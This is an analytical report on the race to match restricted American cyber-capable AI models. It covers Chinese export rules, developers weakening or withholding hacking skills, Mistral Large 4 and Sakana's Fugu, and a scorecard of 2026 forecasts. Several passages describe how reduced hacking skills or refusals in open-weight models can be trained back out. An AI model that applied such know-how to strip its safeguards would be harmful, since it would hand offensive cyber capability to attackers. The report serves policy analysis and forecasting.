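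Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would take effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because the defences affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while the chip limits would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. The defences may slow progress less in cyber skills than he expects in general, since GLM-5.3's gains in exploit development seem to have come largely from practice. The chip limits could do more, because long attacks on defended networks are the tasks that take the most compute to learn.

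Nine months after Mythos Preview's release is 7 January 2027, which is still early in most forecasts of when a rival will match that model. Nine months after GPT-6 Astra's release in early September is early June 2027, around when Moonshot's Kimi K4 may appear. If K4 or GLM-5.5 matches Astra by then, the chip limits and the defences will have added little to the usual lag.

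## Release decisions and capabilities kept from view

If Moonshot or Z.ai matches a restricted American model next year, outsiders may not be able to tell from the version it releases. Every measurement of the lag so far compares models that testers could download or use over the internet. Those comparisons were a fair guide to China's best models while its leading start-ups usually published their strongest ones. Since August 2026, however, Chinese companies have delayed a release, weakened models' hacking skills before releasing them, and withheld a flagship model's weights. American companies also have models that outsiders cannot test.

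### Delayed, reduced and closed releases

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. According to Axios, the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted time to strengthen its safeguards. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. The delay gave defenders two more weeks but probably did little to restrict the model, which refused none of Irregular's attack tasks afterwards.

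Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones, and the company released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The report gives no test scores, so it does not show how large these reductions were.

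Ding and Anderson connect the changes to a Chinese government proposal in October to ban exports of some offensive AI tools. That cannot be the only cause, because Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months earlier. The companies also had evidence of misuse. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that models' cyber ability would reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Alibaba may simply have wanted to sell access to Qwen. ChinaTalk noted that Chinese developers had begun closing their models to make money before July, so Alibaba's decision to close Qwen is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

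### The October draft

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence.

The draft treats the two main cyber skills differently, as the American access rules do. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need only a licence.

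A separate entry covers the strongest models whatever their purpose. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints, source code or training methods of a model that passes any of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Which models pass it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest Chinese runs used about a fifth of that |
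| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| "Global leading" capability, defined as a place in the world's top ten | Unclear, because the ranking may concern overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety or training efficiency |

Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, would pass the second threshold. The third threshold is the hardest to predict, since organisations that rank models often disagree. It also gives companies a reason to advertise less. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, and a similar claim about a later model could help bring that model under the licence.

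China's draft export catalogue would still allow open-weight releases. In an explanation reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, granted more or less on filing. Companies could also sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without a licence. These concessions apply only to restricted technologies, not to banned ones.

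An important question is therefore whether a general model that writes exploits well would count as banned malicious-code technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the category may depend on whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive uses. On that reading, a model like GLM-5.3 would more likely need a licence than face a ban. A company unsure how its model would be classified has a reason to remove its exploit-writing ability before publishing it.

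The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin wrote five days later that the scope of the controls was still unsettled, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still treated them as a proposal on 3 December. One part has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way, until the final catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

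ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, because anything already public would be exempt. For a few months, the draft could therefore speed up some releases and discourage others.

The catalogue governs only exports, so the proposal would not stop a Chinese company from building a model with full cyber capabilities, keeping it, or supplying it to customers in China, including the state.

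### How a developer removes a skill

A developer can weaken a model's hacking ability at several stages. It can filter hacking material out of the pre-training text, so the model learns little about the subject. It can leave cyber tasks out of post-training, so the model has the background knowledge but little practice. Or it can train the full model and then teach it to refuse offensive cyber tasks or perform them badly. A company that runs the model itself can also put a filter in front of it, as Anthropic does with Fable.

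The stage at which a company limits a model's cyber capabilities determines whether a stronger version exists. A company that filtered the pre-training text would have to repeat its most expensive training run to get one. A company that only left out the cyber practice could make a stronger version from the same base model fairly cheaply. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on the same base model in two months, which shows how quickly this can work. A company that trained the full model and weakened it afterwards already has the stronger version. Ding and Anderson do not say which method Tencent and Moonshot used.

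No method removes all of a model's hacking ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. Programming and hacking overlap so much that a company that wants to sell a first-rate programming model has to leave in many of the skills hacking relies on. People who download an open-weight model with reduced hacking ability could train some of it back, though this is harder than training out refusals because it takes computing power and practice tasks.

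### What Beijing says and what it might do

Chinese officials speak of such models mainly as a foreign threat or a danger in private hands. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, wrote about them in September in the internet regulator's journal. He named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using them against China or mention China's own offensive use of AI. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations.

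China's Commerce Ministry said in October that it was worried "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire technology that generates malicious code, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That is a reason to keep the technology from criminals and foreigners, but it still lets the state hold it. Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards Chinese models' cyber skills as strategic assets.

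In July, four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. It could let the developer release the model as usual, give ministries and trusted companies access first, as Anthropic did with its partners, or keep the model secret. Three put the probability of staged access at 45% to 65% and of ordinary release at 20% to 45%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45%.

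The case for ordinary release was that Moonshot had just put out Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny, and one of the writers saw no sign of the government checking new models for cyber or biological risks. Chinese companies have also won users and trust abroad by publishing weights. Another writer argued, however, that the benefits of openness, such as a better image abroad and damage to the Western AI industry, are diffuse, while the harm falls on a security establishment that does not want everyone to be able to hack. State-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity and might be among the first victims.

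In arguing for secrecy, Zhang cites the nuclear weapons programme China hid and the secret cities it built in the Mao era. An AI model is easier to hide than a factory, since nobody outside China knows with confidence how much computing power the country has. Staff make secrecy difficult, because China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad.

Events since July fit the middle course best, but the companies have apparently done much of the staging themselves. Z.ai gave partners early access for two weeks and then published the weights. Tencent and Moonshot released models with less cyber skill. None of this shows that a ministry received a stronger version, but Martin notes that public-facing AI services in China must already pass a government security review and register before launch, so the authorities have a routine opportunity to ask for one.

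Some evidence counts against China having a secret Mythos-class model, at least last summer. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after handing some of the work to open-source models, including DeepSeek's, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Groups with a Mythos-class model would have had little need for DeepSeek's. But a security ministry might give its best tools to a few units and leave other units and contractors to use publicly available models.

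It may be hard to tell from an attack which model was used. In July, an automated system broke into at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts, and the Israeli company Dream, which investigated, could not determine which model the system had used. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use. Developers of open-weight models would see little of that use anyway.

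The Chinese state may also have somewhere to train such a model. Martin recalls that documents leaked earlier in 2026 appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI as well. Such practice networks are scarce, and developers need them to teach a model to carry out whole attacks, the task at which published Chinese models are weakest.

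### American models before release

American companies hide capability mainly by not announcing models as soon as they finish them. Anthropic gave its employees access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber skill in early August, so it must have had a version strong enough to test by then, but it did not release the model until September.

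Those waits are only the part of the delay that outsiders can see. Outsiders seldom know when a company finished training a model, so the full delay before release may be months, and it has probably grown for the strongest cyber models. ChinaTalk wrote in July that the White House had in effect begun to require approval before release. A company can also use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so it benefits from the model long before any rival can copy its answers.

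If the best unreleased American model is six weeks ahead of the best released one, and the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the unreleased model can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long. With a three-month lead, it can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long.

### Which way each error runs

The gap between release dates understates the real lag when an American company delays releasing its model, and overstates it when a Chinese company does. Suppose an American company held a model for u months before releasing it, a Chinese company held the matching model for r months, and the Chinese release came L months after the American one. The real lag, measured from when each company first had its model, is then L + u − r months. If the releases were four months apart, and the American company waited three months and the Chinese company half a month, the real lag is 6.5 months. If both companies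 waited three months, the real lag is four months, the same as the gap between releases.

Reducing a model's skill before release adds more to the measured lag than delaying the release does. If the public version can handle tasks only 1/k as long as the full version can, the measured lag grows by D × log₂ k, where D is the time American models take to double their task length. At 4.7 months per doubling, a Chinese company that cuts its public model's task length by a third adds 2.7 months to its measured lag, and one that cuts it by half adds 4.7 months.

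| What outsiders do not see | How Chinese developers appear | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The unreduced version of a Chinese model | Further behind than they are | 4.7 months if the reduction halves the horizon |
| A Chinese model during a delay before release | Further behind than they are | The length of the delay; two weeks for GLM-5.3's weights |
| A model that the Chinese state keeps secret | Further behind than they are | Unknown |
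| An American model before its release | Closer than they are | Six weeks or more for Mythos Preview |

Only errors about Chinese capabilities affect an estimate of when a rival will match a fixed target such as Mythos Preview. A hidden Chinese model could mean that the date has already passed. Unreleased American models, including any at Anthropic, do not change that date, but they matter when estimating how far ahead the United States is now.

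Whether a reduction counts as an error also depends on the attacker. For a hospital that fears ransomware gangs, the longer lag is correct, because the public versions are the ones the gangs can get. A foreign ministry that fears Chinese intelligence should assume the lag is shorter than the tests show.

Reducing models' cyber capabilities before release also makes American policy harder to judge. If Chinese developers halved their models' cyber horizons before release, a real lag of five months would look like 9.7 months. That is more than the nine months that Tom's Hardware forecast from limits on rented chips and defences against distillation. A reader in the summer of 2027 could easily credit those measures with a delay caused by Beijing's export rules. Comparing a model's lag in programming with its lag in exploit development would not separate the causes, because either a successful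 American block on exploit transcripts or a Chinese decision to remove exploit skill would leave a model strong at programming and weak at exploit development.

### Disclosures and tests that would narrow the uncertainty

The easiest remedy on the American side is for every company to disclose when its staff first used each major model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Forecasters could then measure u instead of guessing it.

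Tencent and Moonshot could publish cyber scores for their models before and after the reduction and say at which stage they made it. When a model's weights are public, AISI or CAISI could do part of this work without the company by training the reduced model on cyber practice tasks and reporting how much skill came back for how much computing power. If most of it came back with little computing power, the reduction was shallow and the company could have a strong version whenever it wanted one. Outsiders can't do this with a model like the new Qwen, which they can test only through Alibaba's service with whatever filters Alibaba applies. Alibaba would have to switch the filters off for testers, as American companies do for AISI.

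KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported in October that Washington and Beijing were making progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Notification would come after something had gone wrong, so it would not reveal what models can do. It would be better for each government to test its own companies' strongest models, released or not, on the same sealed cyber range and exchange the scores. Neither government could check that the other had included its best model, and both have reasons to leave it out, but even incomplete scores would establish a minimum for each side's ability.

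A model that the Chinese state is determined to hide would escape all of these measures. Outsiders would have to rely on leaks, on researchers who disappear from public work, and on attacks. In September Martin reported that vulnerability reports had reached record levels since June but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. The lack of such a rise is some evidence that no group was using a Mythos-class model on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service was using one, because a service would have every reason to use it sparingly.

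## Developers in Europe, Japan and other countries

A model that matches the restricted American ones could also come from an American ally. Companies in Europe and Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips far more easily than Chinese companies can, and Beijing's export rules don't apply to them. So far, only one of them, the French company Mistral, seems to have trained a model of its own close to the leading Chinese ones. In June, Axios counted a Japanese system among those advancing faster than intelligence agencies had expected, but that system works largely by directing other companies' models.

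### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a three-year-old company in Paris, opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after about three more weeks of training. The model has about a trillion parameters. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

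Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave the Large 4 preview 38.4 on version 4.3.2 of its general Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7, GLM-5.3 44.8 and Kimi K3 43.6, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 first among models from outside the United States and China, but that at least five Chinese open-weight models beat it. The best of them, from the phone maker Xiaomi, scored 46.

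Nobody seems to have published an estimate of Mistral's lag in months, but an earlier result gives a rough upper limit. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier at its release in April, or level with the American models of August 2025. An apparent August update of that model scores 36 on the index, two points below Large 4. If the update is no worse than the original, Large 4 was at most about 14 months behind when the preview opened. This estimate combines two different indexes, so it could be wrong by several months.

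On cyber skills, Artificial Analysis has a separate index that combines three tests.

| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI, US) | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, China) | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, US) | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai, China) | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 |
| Large 4 preview (Mistral, France) | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
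| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, US) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, US) | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

The index matches a plain average of the three tests. Mistral's Large 4 came first on CyberGym-E2E, in which a model reproduces a known flaw in open-source software and then repairs it. Astra and Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing on that test because they declined tasks. Averaged over the other two tests, Astra scores 50% and Large 4 scores 33.5%, the lowest of the seven models. Mistral's claim to be among the world's top five on this index therefore depends partly on refusals by the American models. Refusals don't fully explain its CyberGym-E2E lead, because it also beat the Chinese models, which show no sign of having refused.

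Mistral's own tests add little evidence. Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 security-contest challenges. In a 40-minute contest, Large 4 solved 18 of 19 tasks, two more than GLM-5.2, according to Gerke's *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said at the launch that Large 4 was better than the Chinese models in some areas, including cyber, but he did not name a model or a benchmark (Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*).

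Reports on the finished version of Mistral Large 4 disagree about its programming ability. Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* reports coding scores above those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's revised tests exposed weaknesses in programming but supported the cyber claims. The disagreement matters because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general coding skill. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 22.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 38.9% for GLM-5.3 and 59.6% for Astra.

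None of these tests shows whether Large 4 can build a complete exploit or carry out a whole attack. AISI and CAISI appear to have published no evaluation of it, so it is unknown how far its cyber capabilities lag behind those of US models. The security company Orange Cyberdefense plans to test it in depth.

Mistral raised €3 billion ($3.4 billion) in its latest funding round, Cybernews reports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size at the frontier in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Mistral would have to spend nearly all the money from that round, or more, to buy one. It trained Large 4 on about 4% as many chips.

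### Sakana AI's Fugu

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, launched Fugu in June. Fugu is a language model that Sakana trained to call other models. It splits a request into parts, sends them to a pool of models that can include copies of itself, then checks the answers and combines them. Sakana does not disclose which models it uses for a given request (The Indian Express' *What is Fugu, Sakana's new AI agent-orchestrator to help navigate export controls?*). For its benchmarks, the pool included American models such as Claude Opus (The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026)).

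Sakana's claim to match Mythos is based on its own scores, which it compared with figures from the other developers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that does not test hacking, Fugu scored 95.5% and Mythos Preview 94.6%, a difference of about two questions. Early users found Fugu slow and its work worse than Fable's, though they liked its code reviews. Artificial Analysis's ranking of Large 4 suggests that the company either did not count Fugu as a model or scored it lower.

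In July Sakana added a version called Fugu-Cyber, but no independent cyber test of it seems to have appeared. In September it released a second Fugu Ultra, which it says no longer needs the frontier models in its pool (Sakana AI, *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*, 2026). If so, Fugu would still work without American models, though presumably less well. The company's Security Research Group, set up in November, works on defence and publishes its research (Sakana AI, 2026), so there is no sign that Sakana is trying to train its own equivalent of Mythos.

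Sakana sells Fugu as protection against losing access to top models. Its chief executive, David Ha, wrote after the June order that such access "can disappear overnight". Fugu gives customers some protection because it can switch to another supplier if one fails. But an order covering every American developer would leave it with the open-weight models, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

### Governments with money and few models

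Several governments have much more money than Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey listed the main programmes as of mid-2026.

| Place | Money | Computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Five-gigawatt campus agreed with the United States | Falcon, open-weight |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts targeted | Arabic-language models |
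| European Union | €200 billion targeted | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | None of its own |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing | Isambard-AI, about 5 megawatts | A national open-weight model due in late 2026 |

The Emirati sum would buy 30 to 50 clusters of 100,000 chips, so money alone does not explain why Falcon has not caught up. The Emirates have to accept American export conditions and limit their cooperation with China, and experienced researchers are scarce everywhere. The British supercomputer draws about a thirtieth of the power of one frontier cluster. In June the Italian company Domyn announced an open model, Europa, for the European Union's 24 official languages. Artificial Analysis scored every model it had ranked from these places below Large 4. There seem to be no independent cyber tests of these models.

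### Why allies may prefer access

A government that wants Mythos-class defence can try to build a comparable model or ask for access to an American one. Building one is slow, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027, excluding data centres. Access provides the strongest tools now, and several allied agencies can already use OpenAI's.

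A homegrown model would also be weaker. If Mistral's 14-month ceiling held for cyber skills and the American time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, the French model would reliably handle tasks about an eighth as long as the American model could. A defender with access to both would use the American model for the hardest work.

Allies do not get equal access to US models. Britain's AISI was testing Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, while organisations outside Anthropic's partner programme waited. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the June order for the restricted Mythos model, but users abroad did not regain the public model until 1 July. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, says some of his customers have little or no access to closed models to defend themselves with (Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette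 magique*).

Mistral aims its sales pitch at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. During the preview it also gave selected security companies and state authorities a version with fewer limits, much as Anthropic did with its partners, but access stayed restricted for only about three weeks. Once the weights are out, "it's impossible to contain access", Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He meant this as a benefit to customers, but it applies to criminals too. The model refuses 97% of dangerous requests, according to Punto Informatico, but users can train such refusals out.

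### The argument for sovereign capability

Woodward and Rogoyski published the fullest version of the argument in August, without peer review. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the country producing them can withdraw them in days. They expect attackers to have strong models anyway, through open weights or by abusing commercial accounts, so a country could face AI-assisted attacks when its own defenders have lost access to them. Training a frontier model would solve this, but they think almost no country can afford it. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models on domestic machines, shared regional computing, trained staff and ordinary security work.

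The paper's first premise is stronger now than when it was written. The paper relied on tests from March in which no public model completed a simulated company attack, and it allowed that AI might stop improving. Two OpenAI models have since solved AISI's Zero Energy range. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security. The paper also says that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, and that a poor country would gain more today by fixing those than by training models.

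The evidence that the United States might withdraw access to its models is one episode that lasted less than three weeks and also cut off American customers. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. They compare the situation to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built Galileo because Washington could deny it access to GPS, even though the two were allies. The comparison explains why a country would want its own frontier model better than how it could sustain one. A satellite network stays useful for many years, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so the country would have to keep paying for new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020.

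Their cost premise can be checked against Mistral. They say better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by half about every eight months, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. A developer aiming at last year's frontier therefore needs roughly seven to ten times less than the leaders (2.4 × 2.8 to 3.5 × 2.8). Mistral had 26 times fewer chips than a typical frontier cluster, which would put it 17 to 21 months behind, but it was at most 14 months behind according to the index scores. Mistral may have trained for longer than the leaders do, or learned from methods that Chinese developers publish. Either way, coming within about a year of the frontier seems to take fewer chips than their figures imply. Many of their other cost figures come from consultancies and trade websites, and they describe all of them as uncertain.

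Mistral still trails Astra by 14 index points and depends on American chips, so it does not refute their main conclusion, but it does improve the fallback they recommend. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, while compressed versions of Mistral's Large 4 need four to eight Nvidia chips, according to Journal du Net. A hospital group or a small ministry could afford those chips, and would not have to rely on a Chinese model whose successors Beijing might withhold.

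### Whether any of them will match first

A Chinese developer will very probably match Mythos Preview before any of these companies does. In Anthropic's test in September, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and no comparable result exists for Mistral's Large 4. Adding Mistral's maximum lag of 14 months to April 2026 gives June 2027, assuming the company is as good at exploits as it is in general. Most forecasts for China are earlier.

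To match the restricted US capabilities before the Chinese companies do, Mistral would need many more chips, along with practice networks and exploit tasks for post-training. The European Union's planned sites could supply the chips, but they will not be ready in time to put Mistral ahead. The Chinese companies would also have to be delayed, which the American rule on rented chips might cause. Mistral could instead train a Chinese open-weight model further on cyber tasks, such as GLM-5.3, which it already sells access to. That would be faster than starting from its own model, but would usually leave Mistral slightly behind the Chinese company that made the original.

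Mistral has a better chance of leading among models that anyone can download. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba have begun to hold back hacking skills or weights. If Z.ai and DeepSeek do the same, the strongest cyber model that criminals can run on their own machines could be French, even while stronger Chinese models are available through a hosted service or kept inside a ministry. Because the weights of Mistral's Large 4 are public, AISI and CAISI can check how close Mistral is to that position without its help, by running the model on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, as they did with Kimi K3.

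## How the 2026 forecasts have fared and how uncertain new ones are

By early December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the dates predicted in the first forecasts of a rival model had arrived. Chinese models have probably matched Mythos Preview at finding bugs, and one has nearly equalled it on a benchmark of exploit development. None has been shown to attack a whole network as reliably. The same forecast can therefore be right, too slow or too fast, depending on which of these abilities counts as a match.

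### Bug finding, exploits and whole attacks

Bug finding is the hardest of the three to score. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted disclosed flaws instead. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing partners had up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

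If that is right, Chinese developers had little catching up to do. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks in June, and GLM-5.3 is stronger. GLM-5.3 therefore probably matches Mythos Preview at finding bugs, though nobody has measured this. The main evidence against a match is Semgrep's August test, where GLM-5.3 found 14% of the real flaws and Opus 5 found 59%, but Opus 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

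Anthropic says developers outside the United States have already caught up on exploit development. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3's near-equal performance on ExploitBench. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, supports their claim. Barry disagrees in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, because Epoch's index places GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February. Anthropic benefits from alarm about these models, but its claim also makes its own forecasts look too slow.

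The gap between US models and those developed elsewhere is clearest in completing whole attacks. On The Last Ones, the best published result for a Chinese model seems to be Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview's first checkpoint and six for the newer one.

GLM-5.3 also appears to trail Mythos Preview on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, so its rate would be at most 23%, even if it had solved those three every time. The two models may not have faced identical scenarios.

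### The scorecard

The table applies the three tests to each forecast that implied a date. It counts a match on ExploitBench as a match in exploit development, a choice that readers who prefer Epoch's index would reject. "Early" means the match came before the forecast window opened.

| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Window | Bug finding | Exploit development | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
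| Logan Graham | April | Mythos Preview, by any other company | October 2026 to October 2027 | Probably met, early | Met early, by OpenAI in July | Met early, by OpenAI in April |
| Alex Stamos | April | Leading models at finding bugs, by open-weight models | About October 2026 | Probably met for the models of April, not for Opus 5 | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Chris McGuire | April | Mythos Preview, by Chinese models | About 7 November 2026 | Probably met | Met about three months early | Missed |
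| Dario Amodei | May | Mythos Preview, by Chinese models | November 2026 to May 2027 | Probably met, early | Met early | Open |
| Anthropic | June | Mythos-class models, by many companies | December 2026 to June 2027 | Open | Open | Open |
| Elon Musk | June | Fable 5, by Chinese models | January to March 2027 | Unclear | Open | Open |
| Tang Jie | June | Fable 5, by Chinese models | By the end of 2026 | Unclear | Open | Open |
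| scaling01 | July | Mythos Preview's score on a general index | December 2026 to June 2027 | Not forecast | Not forecast | Not forecast |

Graham's six-month forecast covered OpenAI and was wrong about it. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. By July the leading American models were well ahead of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anyone who read the six months as a minimum had almost no time, although the companies that caught up had safeguards and could vet their customers.

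The crudest method, adding a measured lag to a model's release date, did best on exploits. Adding AISI's lag of 131 days to the release of Mythos Preview gives 16 August, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, though it held back the weights for two more weeks. McGuire's estimate of seven months, which was for AI in general, was too long. Adding a lag did badly on whole attacks, where the lag AISI measured on The Last Ones gave 28 October and no match has appeared.

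Musk and Tang named Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. That model completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, making it a slightly harder target than Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have compared it with GLM-5.3 with the safeguards off. Tang has until 31 December. If his critics judge by the public version of Fable 5, he could already claim success using Z.ai's own CyberGym figures. That is a reason not to accept a score from either side's developer.

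Some forecasts cannot be scored because no event would prove them wrong. The Five Eyes warned of AI capable of crippling governments within months, and Sacks gave a lag without naming a model.

Several people also forecast what would happen once such a model was freely available. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" with little visible harm, so an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", he revisited this view on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" understated an expensive change in how the industry maintains software. "By all measures" was too strong, since GLM-5.3 has not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index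 or on whole attacks. The disclosures do not show whether he was right, because defenders with American models also find and publish flaws.

### Sources of uncertainty

Evaluators have published cyber lags in months for only three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Z.ai made two of them, so a forecast based on these lags is largely about one company, whose next flagship is already late. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot cut back cyber skills before release, so results from the newest models may not make forecasts more reliable. A poor score for Kimi K3.1 Pro could mean that Moonshot had fallen behind or had removed the skill.

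The tests also involve few attempts. A rival as good as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with a true success rate of 30%, would have about a 38% chance of finishing The Last Ones at most twice in ten attempts, so scoring slightly below that checkpoint is weak evidence that a rival is less capable. A rival as good as the newer checkpoint, with a true success rate of 60%, would have less than a 1% chance of doing as poorly as Kimi K3.

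Most of the lags predate the April jump, and the size of that jump is uncertain. Epoch estimates it at seven months, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Adding the ends of that interval to a lag of four to seven months gives a match between 7 November 2026 and 7 December 2027. This 13-month window leaves out the uncertainty from chips, distillation and Chinese release decisions.

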